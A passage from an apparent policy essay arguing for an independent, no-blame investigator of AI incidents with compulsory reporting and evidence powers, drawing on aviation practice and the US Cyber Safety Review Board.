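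This would have suited the Hugging Face intrusion well. One team could have compared both companies' records, checked what OpenAI had learned from the outage in early July, and told other developers what to fix. The public would not have had to work out what happened from the companies' separate announcements.

An AI incident can be easier to hide than a plane crash, because the only record may be a transcript that nobody has read. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore need compulsory reporting and a rule against deleting records. It would also need legal power to demand evidence, and it would have to choose its cases because there would be too many minor incidents to investigate them all. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 on similar lines, had no power to demand evidence and relied on companies to cooperate. It still produced a highly critical report on a breach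 at Microsoft, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025, leaving other investigations unfinished.

A no-blame investigator also can't hold anyone to account in Bovens's sense, because it imposes no consequences. This need not be a problem if the FTC or the Commission can punish companies separately. They would have to gather some of their own evidence, and a company might tell the accident investigators things it wants to keep from regulators. Aviation has used this arrangement for decades. For a serious break-in, it seems better than waiting for the developer's own report. Developers could keep searching their transcripts for smaller incidents and let outsiders check a sample of the results.
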